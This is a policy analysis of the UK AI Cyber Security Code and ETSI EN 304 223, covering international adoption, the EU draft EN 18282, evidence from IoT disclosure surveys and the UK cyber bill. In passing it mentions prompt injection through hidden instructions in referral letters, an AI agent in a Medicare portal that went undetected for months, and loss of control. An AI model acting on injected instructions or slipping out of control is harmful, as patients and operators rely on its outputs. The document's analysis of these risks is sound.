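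One remedy is to follow a single event through the records. The assessor could pick a £15 refund from last month's log and ask which model version issued it, what the system prompt said that day, and who approved the chatbot's access to the refund system. A retailer that keeps an inventory and an audit trail should be able to answer within an hour or so, while one that wrote its documents just for the assessment will probably struggle. This test takes longer and costs more than reading a policy, so a small firm might reasonably limit it to the system that could do the most damage.

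Even a good assessment of a chatbot soon goes out of date because chatbots change so often. When ETSI announced TS 104 008, a method for automated, ongoing assessment, it argued that audits at a single point in time are no longer enough (ETSI, 2026). The specification, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (ETSI, 2026), comes from ETSI's committee on testing methods, not the one responsible for EN 304 223, and covers quality and safety as well as security.

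The retailer could apply the same idea by comparing the chatbot's permissions with the approved list every night. If the chatbot gained access to supplier contracts on Tuesday, the retailer would find out on Wednesday instead of at next year's audit. A program cannot check whether staff know how to shut the chatbot down during an attack, so the retailer would still need to rehearse a shutdown with them.

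## How the UK seeks adoption abroad

A British company that has tested its AI system against EN 304 223 gains little abroad unless foreign customers and governments accept the same requirements. In the Call for Views, DSIT linked the project to the National Cyber Strategy, which aims to build international support for technology that is secure by design. From the start, the government planned to write a national code, take it to a standards body, and then persuade other governments and companies to use the result. By late 2026 it had completed the first two steps and hardly begun the third.

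In June 2026 the UK government published *Shaping Tomorrow*, its first strategy for digital standards. The strategy treats influence over such standards as a national interest and presents EN 304 223 as evidence of British leadership. The government also wants partners beyond its traditional allies, including developing countries, and promises to report on its progress every year.

### Why DSIT chose ETSI

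DSIT's *Government response to the Call for Views on the Cyber Security* (2025) gives three reasons for choosing ETSI: industry has a key role there, the standards are free, and the process is "usually fast". DSIT did not argue against the alternatives one by one. It called the work of ISO (a worldwide body of national standards organisations), CEN-CENELEC and the ITU important and promised to monitor it.

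DSIT was right about speed, as ETSI turned the Code into a European Standard in about ten months. CEN and CENELEC set up their joint AI committee in June 2021, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, but their draft on AI security did not reach public consultation until May 2026. A year earlier, Kroet (2025) reported in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* that their work for the AI Act was behind schedule.

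The comparison is a bit unfair to CEN-CENELEC. DSIT handed ETSI a finished text, while CEN-CENELEC had to write requirements to fit a law. The EU then amended that law through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, when the draft was still out for comment. Speed also has drawbacks. ETSI published EN 304 223 with wrong clause numbers. CEN-CENELEC now allow some drafts to skip the final vote if the consultation goes well, and comments on those drafts will have to wait for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

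Free access is probably the best of the three reasons. Anyone can download EN 304 223 for free, whereas the German standards body charges at least €149.80 for the draft of the rival EU standard, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). That price will not matter to a bank, but a volunteer who publishes a model, or a shop that only wants to find out whether the standard is relevant, may well decide not to pay.

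The argument about industry is true of ETSI in general but matters less for this standard. Companies can join ETSI directly, and it has over 900 members from more than 60 countries. In ISO, companies work through national bodies, and the UK government describes the ITU as mostly driven by governments, with limited rights for companies. But ETSI's members changed almost nothing in DSIT's provisions, and national organisations cast the deciding votes. Industry had far more effect on the text through the 2024 consultation, which DSIT could have held whichever standards body it chose.

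DSIT probably had other reasons for choosing ETSI too. The NCSC had worked with ETSI's AI experts since 2019, ETSI had already turned the device code into a successful standard, and the British Standards Institution could vote there. ISO would have taken longer but might have given the text a wider reach, because its members come from around the world and its standards aren't labelled "European". The UK could still propose the text to ISO. Singapore did something similar when its device label led to work on an ISO framework.

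### Four ways for a standard to spread

| Route | Who has to act | Result for EN 304 223 by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| National adoption | National standards organisations | Several have adopted it, as ETSI's rules require |
| Reference in law or public procurement | Parliaments, ministries, regulators | No foreign example is apparent |
| Mutual recognition | Two governments that each have a label, certificate or law | None for AI |
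| Demands by large buyers | Companies and public bodies | Possible, but no prominent foreign example |

National adoption is the easiest route and the weakest evidence of interest. Estonia, Slovenia and Austria have adopted the standard, but ETSI's rules required them to. Serbia, which is outside the EU, published it on 31 March 2026, ETSI's deadline for national bodies to announce the standard, so it was probably following the same rules. These adoptions don't show that any company in the four countries uses the standard.

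A reference in law has much more effect. Australia, for example, began enforcing security rules for smart devices based on ETSI's device standard on 4 March 2026. Three Australian government bodies, including the national cyber security agency, belong to ETSI, according to *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems*, published by the trade publication IDM. IDM also presents EN 304 223 as relevant to Australian organisations, but Australia does not appear to have given it a similar legal role.

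The UK's mutual recognition agreement with Singapore covers consumer devices, for which Singapore has a label and the UK has a law. For AI security, the UK has no label, certificate or law based on the Code that other governments could recognise, and ETSI has apparently not finished its test specification.

The UK may be able to promote the ETSI standard through its cyber partnership with Japan. Sidley's *Geopolitics and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Japan announced the partnership on 31 January 2026 and that it includes aligning standards for critical infrastructure and supply chains. Both increasingly include AI systems, but agreeing to align standards does not commit Japan to adopting this one.

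As a large buyer, the British government could encourage foreign developers to adopt the standard without persuading other countries to sign a treaty. Some respondents to the 2024 consultation suggested that it use procurement to promote the Code. DSIT replied only that it was working with procurement colleagues to keep their work aligned. If hospitals and ministries bought only from suppliers that met the standard, American and Asian developers would have to comply or give up those contracts. The government would need to start with a few important systems so as not to exclude small suppliers.

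### The EU is writing its own standard

The EU is the hardest place for the UK to win adoption, because the EU's AI Act already sets legal requirements for AI cyber security. Article 15(5) requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. The Act regulates these systems most strictly because they could harm health, safety or fundamental rights. Where appropriate, they must have measures against poisoned data, poisoned models, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

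Harmonised standards are meant to fill in the detail of Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which does not prescribe particular techniques. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards covering Articles 9 to 15.

The draft for Article 15(5) is prEN 18282, published as CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). It differs from ETSI's standard in several ways.

| | EN 304 223 | Draft EN 18282 |
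|---|---|---|
| Systems | All AI systems meant for use | High-risk systems, though others can use it |
| Subject | AI risks and some ordinary security | AI risks only |
| Order | Stages of a system's life | Kinds of attack, with measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control most of them |
| Prompt injection | No definition | Definitions of the direct and indirect forms |
| Testing | Security tests; no mention of red teaming | Separate sections on poisoning, adversarial, confidentiality and red-team tests |
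| Pass or fail | No criteria | A section on acceptance criteria |
| Legal effect in the EU | None | Presumption of conformity, if the Commission cites it |

The EU draft is stronger on several points where DSIT's text is weak. It has a section on how much testers should assume an attacker knows about the system, which affects the result of almost any test. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider can use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. This leaves some of the same room for disagreement as "proportionate" does in the Code, but the provider at least has to record its reasons.

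EN 304 223 is broader than CEN-CENELEC's work. It covers staff training, incident plans and disposal, and it gives duties to organisations that run AI systems as well as those that build them. CEN-CENELEC leave ordinary cyber security to other standards and put organisational controls in an annex of recommendations.

Suppose the integrator from the hospital example sells its summarising tool in Paris, and the tool counts as high-risk. If the integrator meets every provision of EN 304 223, it will have a threat model, test results and records of its training data, which are useful evidence under Article 15. But it will still have to convince the authorities that these measures are enough. If it follows a harmonised EN 18282 instead, the authorities must start by presuming that its measures are enough. A company that can afford to follow only one of the two standards would therefore be sensible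 to choose EN 18282 for this product.

ETSI wrote in May 2026 that EN 304 223 is "positioned to support implementation" of the Act's cyber security provisions. This fairly describes the practical help the standard offers, but a buyer could easily take it to mean that the standard has legal standing. The EU draft, EN 18282, has no normative references (outside documents that users must apply to comply), so a company could follow all of it without reading ETSI's standard.

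The EU standard was not ready by late 2026. Its consultation in Germany ran until 15 July, and CEN-CENELEC may need to revise the draft before publication. The quality management standard for the Act is further along, but a commercial catalogue labelled it "Not Harmonized" after its vote closed in June, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Until the Commission cites an AI security standard, EN 304 223 is a reasonable way for companies to prepare, though they should expect to do more work later.

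### No place in the Cyber Resilience Act standards

ETSI has an official role in developing standards for the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements. The European Commission requested these standards from all three European standards bodies, including ETSI (*Commission Implementing Decision of 3.2.2025 on a standardisation request*, 2025). On 13 August 2026, ETSI made 17 final drafts available for approval. They cover products including operating systems, browsers, firewalls, password managers, toys and wearables (Poireault, *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA*, 2026). None is specifically for AI systems.

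Some of these products contain AI. A company selling a browser with a built-in assistant, for example, would have to use the browser standard to show that the product complies with the Act. It could use EN 304 223 to think about the assistant's permissions, but doing so would not give the product a presumption of conformity. ETSI expected to publish the 17 standards by December 2026. The first standard supporting the Act came out on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

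The EU's broader policy also relies on its own laws. Its July 2026 plan for AI and cyber security draws on the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, according to Telecompaper's *EU rolls out AI cybersecurity action plan*. To gain an official role in this system, EN 304 223 would need a new request from the Commission or a prominent place in another standard.

### Who may decide on standards for EU law

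Even if the Commission requested a new version of EN 304 223, the UK would have little control over the result. In February 2022 the Commission proposed changing the EU's rules on standards because it was worried about the voting power of multinational companies in ETSI, as the French AI news site ActuIA reported. The EU adopted the change that December as Regulation (EU) 2022/2480.

The regulation applies to standards that the Commission requests. It reserves three kinds of decision for the national standards bodies of EU and European Economic Area countries:

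- whether to accept or refuse the request
- whether to start the projects needed to fulfil it
- whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the standard that results

Companies and British experts can still write drafts and comment on them, but the British Standards Institution has no vote on any of these decisions. The rule also restricts industry's key role in ETSI, which DSIT had praised.

The UK therefore had to choose between control and legal force, and for EN 304 223 it kept control.

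The British Standards Institution (BSI) can comment on the EU's draft but has no vote on it. BSI's *Artificial intelligence — Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026) put the text out for British comment in May. The UK is also listed as a member of CEN-CENELEC, whose members must adopt European Standards nationally without alteration. BSI may therefore publish the EU standard alongside the British-written one that it helped to approve.

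According to ActuIA, the European Commission had planned to include ETSI, CEN and CENELEC in its work on AI Act standards, but its draft request of December 2022 named only CEN and CENELEC. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, wrote in *Standardisation Request AI* that it was "highly concerned" about ETSI's exclusion. The Commission's doubts about ETSI's voting system probably contributed to the decision. By the time of the Cyber Resilience Act request, a new rule had limited the votes that worried the Commission, which may explain why that request included ETSI.

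### Competing frameworks in the United States and Asia

American agencies helped the NCSC write the 2023 guidelines on which DSIT based its draft, so the UK began with some support in Washington. But backing guidelines is much easier than adopting another country's requirements. The US also has its own framework to promote, NIST's risk management framework, which the United States Studies Centre, a research centre in Sydney, describes as "exportable". The centre also finds that successive administrations have favoured voluntary standards. A voluntary British standard fits that approach in principle, but an American agency has no obvious reason to recommend it over NIST's documents.

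ETSI has tried to make the choice less stark by matching its provisions to NIST's profile for AI and cyber security and to Singapore's AI security guidelines. A company that already follows one of them can see which records it can reuse, which saves work. But neither NIST nor Singapore has to accept compliance with ETSI's standard in return.

Singapore is a competitor as well as a partner. Its Cyber Trust mark, a certificate for organisations with good security practices, now covers AI. Kong and Goh report in *Singapore's Cyber Trust mark expansion and growing international adoption* that others are referring to the mark and adopting it abroad, especially in South-East Asia. A company in Jakarta that wants to reassure customers might prefer the mark to EN 304 223 because it comes with a certificate that customers can ask to see. Many buyers will not notice that the mark concerns a whole organisation,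 while EN 304 223 concerns AI systems.

Large technology companies have less need of the Code or the standard. Google, Microsoft, Cisco and Amazon had published their own guidance on AI security or responsible AI before DSIT's draft, and DSIT cited that guidance in support of its principles. A company that already describes its security in its own terms has little reason to describe it again in ETSI's unless customers or governments ask. The ETSI article of May 2026 credits industry experts with help on the standard but does not name a company that has adopted it.

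### More influence, or one more text to follow?

The first argument for the UK's strategy is that British officials wrote the requirements and got them through ETSI with hardly a word changed. Companies that adopted the Code early are therefore already close to complying with a European Standard, as DSIT had predicted. Foreign officials who need a list of requirements can copy a free, numbered text instead of starting from scratch. If they do, British companies will find the rules in those countries familiar.

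Foreign governments take time to base rules on a standard. ETSI adopted its device standard in June 2020, and the Australian rules based on it took effect almost six years later. The lack of foreign laws citing EN 304 223 within a year of its adoption is therefore only weak evidence that the strategy has failed.

The government's economic case is less convincing. The government cites a study that attributes about 23% of British economic growth since 2000 to standards. That estimate covers standards in general, many of which other countries wrote, so it does not show how much the UK gains from writing one itself.

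Evans and Noro (2026) argue in *Defragmenting international cybersecurity regulations* that companies spend money on duplicate compliance that they could have spent on security. Under NIS2, the EU's law on essential services, a company active across the EU may face 27 national versions of rules that were meant to be common. By mid-2025 only 14 countries had fully put NIS2 into national law, and their requirements differed. Microsoft supported the research, and large international companies have an interest in fewer rules, but the NIS2 example still supports the argument.

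Companies in the UK already have to track both British and EU requirements. Flack (2026), in *How CISOs Should Navigate a Growing UK-EU Cyber Compliance Squeeze*, describes firms preparing for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill while the Cyber Resilience Act gives manufacturers 24 hours to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. EN 304 223 is another document for them to track. DSIT knew other bodies were working on AI standards when it chose to write its own, and the government's 2026 strategy lists avoiding duplication among its aims.

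However, most of the costs Evans and Noro describe come from laws, whereas EN 304 223 is voluntary. It becomes a burden only when a customer or government demands it on top of similar requirements. So far that seems rare outside the UK, so the standard has caused little fragmentation abroad and given the UK little influence over companies there.

If demand grows, the cost of assessment will depend largely on whether assessors accept each other's work. The integrator might sell its tool in London, where customers ask for EN 304 223, in Paris, where they ask for EN 18282, and in Singapore, where they ask for the Cyber Trust mark. If one set of attack tests costs £15,000 and all three assessors accept the results, the integrator pays £15,000 plus the cost of filling in different forms. If each assessor requires its own tests, the integrator pays £45,000 and may learn little from the second and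 third sets. Evans and Noro recommend mutual recognition for this reason, and cite the agreement between Singapore and South Korea on device labels as a model.

The UK could strengthen its case by using the standard at home. It turned three requirements for devices into law, which gave other governments something to copy and recognise. It now asks them to accept an AI standard that assigns duties to Developers and System Operators, but it has not written that division into its own legislation. During the Lords debates on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, some peers asked why responsibility should fall on the operators of AI and not on the companies that build it. According to Flack, the government replied that the bill should stay technology-agnostic. That may be good lawmaking, since a bill tied to particular technologies would soon be out of date, but another government asked to adopt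 EN 304 223 could reasonably want to know why British law does not refer to it.

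## Whether a voluntary code changes what developers do

No British law obliges anyone to follow the Code, so it improves security only where companies see some advantage in following it. DSIT expected the advantage to come from customers, and in the Call for Views it hoped for a market in which AI companies compete on security. Device makers have had a similar code since 2018, and their record suggests that such a market develops slowly and that a law speeds it up.

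### How a code could reward careful companies

Suppose two companies offer the retailer a chatbot. One has limited the chatbot's permissions, tested it against prompt injection and hired someone to read the logs, and it charges £12,000 a year. The other has done none of this and charges £10,000. The chatbots look the same in demonstrations, so the retailer buys the cheaper one, and the careful company has to lower its price or do less security work.

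The government recognised the problem of information asymmetry in its impact assessment for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, according to Martin (2026) in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*. Martin also quotes Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, who wrote in 2025 that "we know how to build secure products and services" but that the commercial incentives to do so are too weak.

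A published code could strengthen those incentives in several ways, each of which depends on a condition that may not hold.

| Who uses the code | How | What has to be true | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers | They advertise that they comply | Careless companies find it costly to say the same | Anyone can make the claim while there is no agreed test |
| Buyers | They make compliance a contract term | They know about the code and can bargain | Small customers have to accept standard terms |
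| Courts | They compare a company's conduct with the code | Victims can sue, and the code is specific | Many provisions are vague |
| Insurers | They charge compliant companies less | Compliance reduces claims, and insurers can measure this | Insurers need data on many similar companies |

A supplier that falsely claims compliance can be sued, but the buyer first has to discover that the claim is false. The buyer could protect itself with a contractual right to inspect the supplier's records, but it would have to know what to ask for. In DSIT's 2024 survey, most businesses either had no specific expectations of AI companies' security or were unsure.

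Courts could use the code's clearer provisions to help set the standard of care for software companies. Martin reports that US proposals to make these companies liable for flawed code stalled for years, partly because people disagreed about what that standard should be. The duty to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy is one provision courts could use, because compliance is easy to check.

Insurers would need records from many companies to tell whether complying with the Code reduces attacks. If 4% of companies suffered a costly attack on their AI each year and compliance halved this to 2%, an insurer would need records from about 1,100 compliant companies and 1,100 non-compliant ones to have a good chance of detecting the difference within a year. It would also have to account for careful companies being more likely to adopt the Code.

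### Device makers since 2018

The best evidence on whether such incentives work comes from connected devices. Copper Horse, a security company, has checked every year since 2018 how many device makers give outsiders a way to report vulnerabilities, and the IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, publishes the results. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2025* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026) includes the figures for every year so far.

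The researchers identify manufacturers from popular retailers' lists of best-selling connected products around the world, then look for a public way to report vulnerabilities to each one. The first survey covered 331 companies (HiddenWires, *Consumer IoT companies aren’t meeting ‘Vulnerability Disclosure’ guidelines*) and the second covered 330 (IoT Australia, *IoTSF makes a case for mandatory consumer IoT security*, 2020). By 2025 the list had grown to 491. David Rogers, who co-wrote the 2025 survey, also drafted the 2018 code, so he isn't a neutral observer, but Copper Horse publishes its data for anyone to check.

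| Year | Manufacturers with a reporting route | Events that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.7% | DCMS publishes the device code |
| 2019 | 13.3% | ETSI publishes its specification |
| 2020 | 18.9% | ETSI publishes the European Standard |
| 2021 | 21.6% | |
| 2022 | 27.1% | Parliament passes the PSTI Act |
| 2023 | 24.0% | The researchers greatly expand their list |
| 2024 | 35.6% | The UK's legal duties take effect in April |
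| 2025 | 40.5% | |

The share of manufacturers with a disclosure policy rose by about 4.4 percentage points a year between 2018 and 2022, while the code was voluntary. The code may have caused some of that rise, but there are no figures from before 2018 to show whether adoption was already growing. Security researchers had promoted disclosure policies for years, and companies may also have been responding to ETSI's standard, foreign labels or the prospect of a British law. Even if the code caused the entire rise, almost three-quarters of manufacturers still had no reporting route after four years. A disclosure policy is also one of the cheapest measures in the code, since a company can begin with a web page and a monitored email address.

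The largest rise in the series, 11.6 points, came between 2023 and 2024, when the law took effect. The manufacturers that the researchers added in 2023 apparently had fewer policies than those already on the list, which lowered the total. The average rise from 2022 to 2025, only 4.5 points a year, is therefore a misleadingly low measure of the law's effect.

The content of the new policies also suggests that the law had an effect. Panesar and colleagues test whether a manufacturer has a policy and whether it gives some information on how quickly it will respond, because UK law requires both. The share that passed both tests more than doubled in 2024. In 2025, 24 manufacturers already on the list adopted a policy for the first time, and 20 of them included response times. Some cited the British law by name or put the policy in the legal section of their website. A company that only wanted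 to help security researchers would probably have put the policy somewhere easier to find.

Newcomers lower the average. Of the 68 manufacturers that joined the list in 2025, only 16 (24%) had a policy, compared with 43% of the rest. This could be a greater problem for AI, where a small team can adapt an open model and start selling a product within weeks. DSIT would have to keep reaching companies that did not exist when it published the Code.

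### What people actually buy

The survey weights all manufacturers equally, whatever their size, so the researchers also check up to 15 popular manufacturers at each of several retailers.

| Retailers in | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| UK | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| Rest of Europe | 61.4% | 77.3% |
| United States | 45.3% | 77.8% |

These figures come from the counts for each retailer, because the survey's summary swaps the American and European results for 2025. All the popular manufacturers at Currys, John Lewis and Argos had a policy. At Amazon UK, 6 of 15 did not, even though the law had required one for more than a year by then.

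British shops are ahead of American ones, as one would expect if the law works. But the American figure rose faster without a comparable American law. Global companies may have published one policy for all their markets, in which case British law helped American shoppers too. Another likely reason for the faster rise is that the Walmart sample shrank from 29 manufacturers in 2024 to only the top 15 in 2025, and the most popular brands tend to be the most careful.

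Manufacturers that sell to businesses have a much better record. Of the 48 makers of business devices that Copper Horse tracks, 44 have a disclosure policy, even though the British consumer law doesn't protect their business customers. This supports DSIT's theory, because a company buying sensors in bulk can ask questions that a family buying a doorbell would not. The sample is small, though, and these manufacturers may have policies because they are larger. Still, AI developers that sell to banks and hospitals are probably more like this group than like the makers of cheap cameras.

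A published policy also doesn't prove that anyone fixes flaws. Tefal printed the address of its policy in product manuals, but by 2025 the link led to an error page. In 2018 a researcher used the City of York Council's advertised process to report that its recycling app exposed other users' personal data. The council reported the researcher to the police, who found no offence. It later called the researcher's report "well intentioned". An organisation could meet the AI Code's requirement to publish a disclosure policy and still handle reports just as badly.

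### The app store code

DSIT's other precedent is its code for apps and app stores. DSIT wrote in 2024 that "all major app store operators" were implementing it. It is hard to tell whether this is better than the record for devices, because DSIT gave no figures for individual requirements, and a company that is implementing a code may still have most of the work left to do.

A voluntary code could work well in the app market because a handful of operators control most of it. Officials can talk to each operator and notice if one refuses. An operator can also make security a condition of selling through its store, which makes the code mandatory for thousands of app developers.

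Parts of the AI market have a similar structure. If the few companies that provide the leading models adopted the Code, their customers would receive warnings, test results and advance notice of updates without negotiating for them. But a model provider has less control over how customers use its model. It cannot stop the retailer from giving a chatbot access to every supplier contract.

### The missing measure of uptake

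It is unclear how many organisations follow the AI Code. DSIT proposed monitoring and evaluation in the 2024 draft to assess uptake among "key stakeholders", and said it would review the Code as technology, risks and regulation changed. Monitoring was a sensible proposal because a voluntary code produces no licence or inspection records from which to count its users.

The government's largest recent campaign for voluntary action, the Cyber Resilience Pledge, contains no commitments that mention AI. More than 140 businesses had signed it by September 2026, according to the DSIT cyber newsletter. They promised to make cyber security a board responsibility, join an NCSC warning service and require Cyber Essentials in their supply chains. A bank could keep all these promises while using an AI assistant that can send any file to any address.

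Uptake of Cyber Essentials is easier to monitor because organisations receive certificates. The same newsletter reports 61,430 certificates in the year to June 2026. The AI Code has no government certificate, so officials would have to rely on less direct signs of uptake.

Awareness of the Code is the easiest of these to measure, and the government could ask about it in its annual Cyber Security Breaches Survey. But a manager who has heard of the Code may not have acted on it, and a retailer may unknowingly follow much of it because its supplier does. Developers' public commitments would be stronger evidence if they named the product and the provisions. Procurement terms are stronger still, if the buyer checks compliance and rejects suppliers that fail.

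### A study that would give an answer

DSIT's 2024 survey can serve as a baseline, since IFF Research carried it out about a year before the final Code was published. In that survey, 40% of the 239 businesses that used AI said they had security practices specifically for it. A repeat should use the same questions, sectors and mix of company sizes.

If a second survey covered another 239 businesses, a rise of less than about nine percentage points could easily be due to chance. A larger second sample could not reduce that margin below about six points, because the 2024 sample would still be small. These margins also assume random samples, but the 2024 sample was not random.

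A rise would not prove that the Code caused it either, because businesses may have become more careful after reading about attacks. Researchers could compare something the Code requires with something similar that it leaves out. For example, the Code requires developers to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy but not a date when support for a model will end. Both cost little to publish and appear on public web pages. Researchers could check archived copies of 300 AI developers' websites to see what each published in 2024 and 2026.

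Suppose the share of developers with a disclosure policy rose from 30% to 50%, and the share giving support dates rose from 10% to 18%. General concern about security might explain a rise of 8 points in both, leaving 12 points of the rise in disclosure policies that could be due to the Code. Other laws and customers' demands might also have encouraged disclosure policies more than support dates, so this would be good evidence of the Code's effect but not proof.

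An experiment would be more convincing. The government already offers organisations a free half-hour with an adviser on Cyber Essentials. It could recruit 400 small firms that use AI, choose 200 at random and offer them similar help with the AI Code. A year later, assessors who did not know which firms had received the offer could ask all 400 for a list of what their AI systems may do. If 30% of the firms offered help had a list, compared with 15% of the others, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

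The experiment would test the Code together with personal advice, which is probably how a small firm would use it anyway. To learn about large developers, researchers would have to interview their security staff and ask for records from before 2025. If a lab already did everything in the Code, its compliance would not be evidence of the Code's influence.

### From promised AI rules to a cyber bill

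While DSIT was preparing a voluntary code for everyone, the government was also considering binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful general-purpose models. By the time of the Call for Views, the government had argued in a paper for "targeted binding measures" on these companies. Labour promised such rules in its 2024 election manifesto, and the new government repeated the promise in the King's Speech that July.

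No separate law for frontier developers appears to have followed. Ministers turned instead to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which they had introduced in November 2025 for other reasons. The Bill updates 2018 rules on essential services such as energy, water and health care. It also extends regulation to data centres and managed service providers, which run other organisations' IT, as The Record's *Andy Burnham signals continuity on UK cyber policy* (2026) explains.

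On 12 October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks of their own systems. In his written statement, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, announced several measures:

- The government would extend its use of frontier AI to find flaws in its own systems. Two pilots had already found and addressed 1,352 vulnerabilities in 18 departments.
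- Officials would plan how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm.
- Ministers would consider how the Bill could deal with AI-related cyber attacks and loss of control, including the reporting of near misses.
- The government would explore British hardware as a way to verify claims about how companies develop and run AI.

None of these measures would make the Code compulsory. The first should improve the government's own security even if no one else changes their behaviour. The third matters most for AI companies, and the government acted on it quickly. On 19 October it tabled an amendment to help it understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Ministers would then consult industry and set out the details in secondary legislation.

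In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) interprets the new clause much more broadly. On this reading, ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and impose sanctions on those that refuse. If an energy company used an open-weight model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier. The lab in the hospital example might then have legal duties because of a customer it didn't know about.

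Both accounts can be right, since a government that wants to investigate incidents may need powers to inspect and test. How far those powers reach will depend largely on secondary legislation. Smith's complaint about scrutiny is reasonable, because the government introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments.

The Bill had not become law by early December. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

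### Securing a system and reporting an incident

The Code is mostly about securing AI before anything goes wrong. It requires a hospital to limit what its summarising tool can reach and to test the tool before using it. The Bill would require regulated organisations to report a qualifying cyber incident to both the regulator and the NCSC within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, and to send them a fuller report within 72 hours.

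A hospital could report an attack promptly even if it had ignored every protection in the Code, and following the Code carefully would not guarantee that it had no attacks to report. Parliament could therefore pass strong reporting rules that make no AI system more secure when they first take effect.

Reporting still has indirect benefits. DSIT's researchers struggled to find real attacks on AI in 2024, and reports of near misses would be especially informative. If 30 hospitals reported that hidden instructions in referral letters had almost changed an AI summary, the NCSC could warn other hospitals before a patient was harmed. Regulators would also learn which of the Code's 72 provisions would have stopped the attacks.

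However, the 24-hour limit starts only when the organisation becomes aware of the incident, and a hospital that never reads its logs may never become aware. The voluntary Code would not correct this, because it requires operators to keep logs but only recommends analysing them. Carla Baker of Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, that mandatory reporting needs proper oversight of what agents do while they run. She cited an OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal that took months to detect and disclose. Her company sells security products, but the argument is sound.

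The plans Narayan announced also cover loss of control without an attacker, which the Code does not. "AI incident" therefore needs a definition that includes such cases, because an organisation that looked only for attackers would miss them.

The Bill would also make certain providers warn customers whom an incident has probably harmed, which the Code does not require. The duty covers data centres, managed service providers and some digital services, so it would probably not apply to the retailer whose chatbot gave out a false helpline number. If the retailer did warn its customers, many might suspect another fraud. Business Quarter reports that 46% of British adults in a survey for Exclaimer, an email company, had questioned whether a message was genuine.

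### Three departments

The Code almost certainly belongs to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) now. DSIT's cyber security team moved there in July 2026 with its staff and funding, and Martin confirms that DCMS is responsible for national cyber security policy. The government does not appear to have named an owner for the Code itself.

According to The Record, moving AI policy and the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office separated AI security work from the cyber brief for the first time. A third department, for business and science, sponsors a review of product liability that could decide when AI companies must pay for the damage they cause.

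The division creates a practical problem for the Code because the people who would revise it work in a different department from the institute, whose staff know most about how AI agents fail. SC Media UK quotes a commentator who asks whether the two policies can stay coordinated. The Institute for Government, a think tank, found it hard to see why the prime minister had dismantled DSIT.

The Bill kept moving through both Houses that autumn despite the reorganisation. It helped that the cyber minister, Liz Lloyd, kept her brief and held posts in both DCMS and the business department. Some of the warnings were therefore probably too gloomy, including experts' fears of serious disruption to the Bill, reported in Out-Law News' *UK cabinet changes ‘could disrupt cyber security legislation’*. A voluntary code has no parliamentary timetable, so it is easier to neglect than a bill.

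### Should the baseline become law?

The strongest reason to make the baseline compulsory is that insecure AI can harm people who had no say in choosing it. The hospital's patients cannot inspect its summarising tool or buy another one. A large attack can also damage the wider economy. The 2025 hack of Jaguar Land Rover, which was not an attack on AI, cost Britain an estimated £1.9 billion. No customer of a software company has a reason to pay for protection against all the harm an attack could do to others.

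The device survey adds to the case because adoption of a cheap and uncontroversial measure was slow while it was voluntary and rose sharply when it became law. A law also protects careful companies from being undercut by careless ones, which a voluntary code cannot easily do when buyers cannot tell which companies are careful.

In November 2025 the Commons Business and Trade Committee urged ministers to make the code for ordinary software security binding, with penalties. The AI Code supplements that code, so it would be odd for ministers to agree but leave the AI Code entirely voluntary. An integrator would have a legal duty to fix an ordinary software flaw in its tool but could ignore prompt injection.

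There are serious objections to making the code law, and the strongest concern its text. Parliament could not sensibly enact all 49 provisions that contain a requirement as they stand. Some are vague, two contradict each other, and nobody knows what compliance costs. If a regulator fined a company because its protection of model weights was not "proportionate", the company could reasonably reply that no one had told it how much protection would have been enough.

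The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, has argued that liability for software companies would stifle innovation. Smith points out that Britain depends on American and Chinese models and might receive them later if it regulates their developers. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the US, companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU.

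These figures support her less than she suggests. The EU has a binding AI Act and the UK does not, yet their figures differ by only four percentage points, and other laws may account for part of that gap. Losing access to even a few models could still matter if they were the best at finding software flaws. Britain already depends on US decisions for access. The Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the US from examining frontier models, and the AI Security Institute had only recently resumed its tests when Muncaster wrote in October.

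A law can also be weak in practice. The Record reports that the government moved to weaken proposed security protections for telecoms networks after telecoms companies complained about cost and practicality. AI companies would presumably lobby too, and a law weakened by their lobbying might achieve less than a demanding voluntary code backed by large customers.

Liability is another route. In the October 2026 budget, the government promised to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches. The Law Commission is already consulting, until 14 January, on whether the law on defective products should cover software and AI. Martin expects officials to consider extending the PSTI Act as well.

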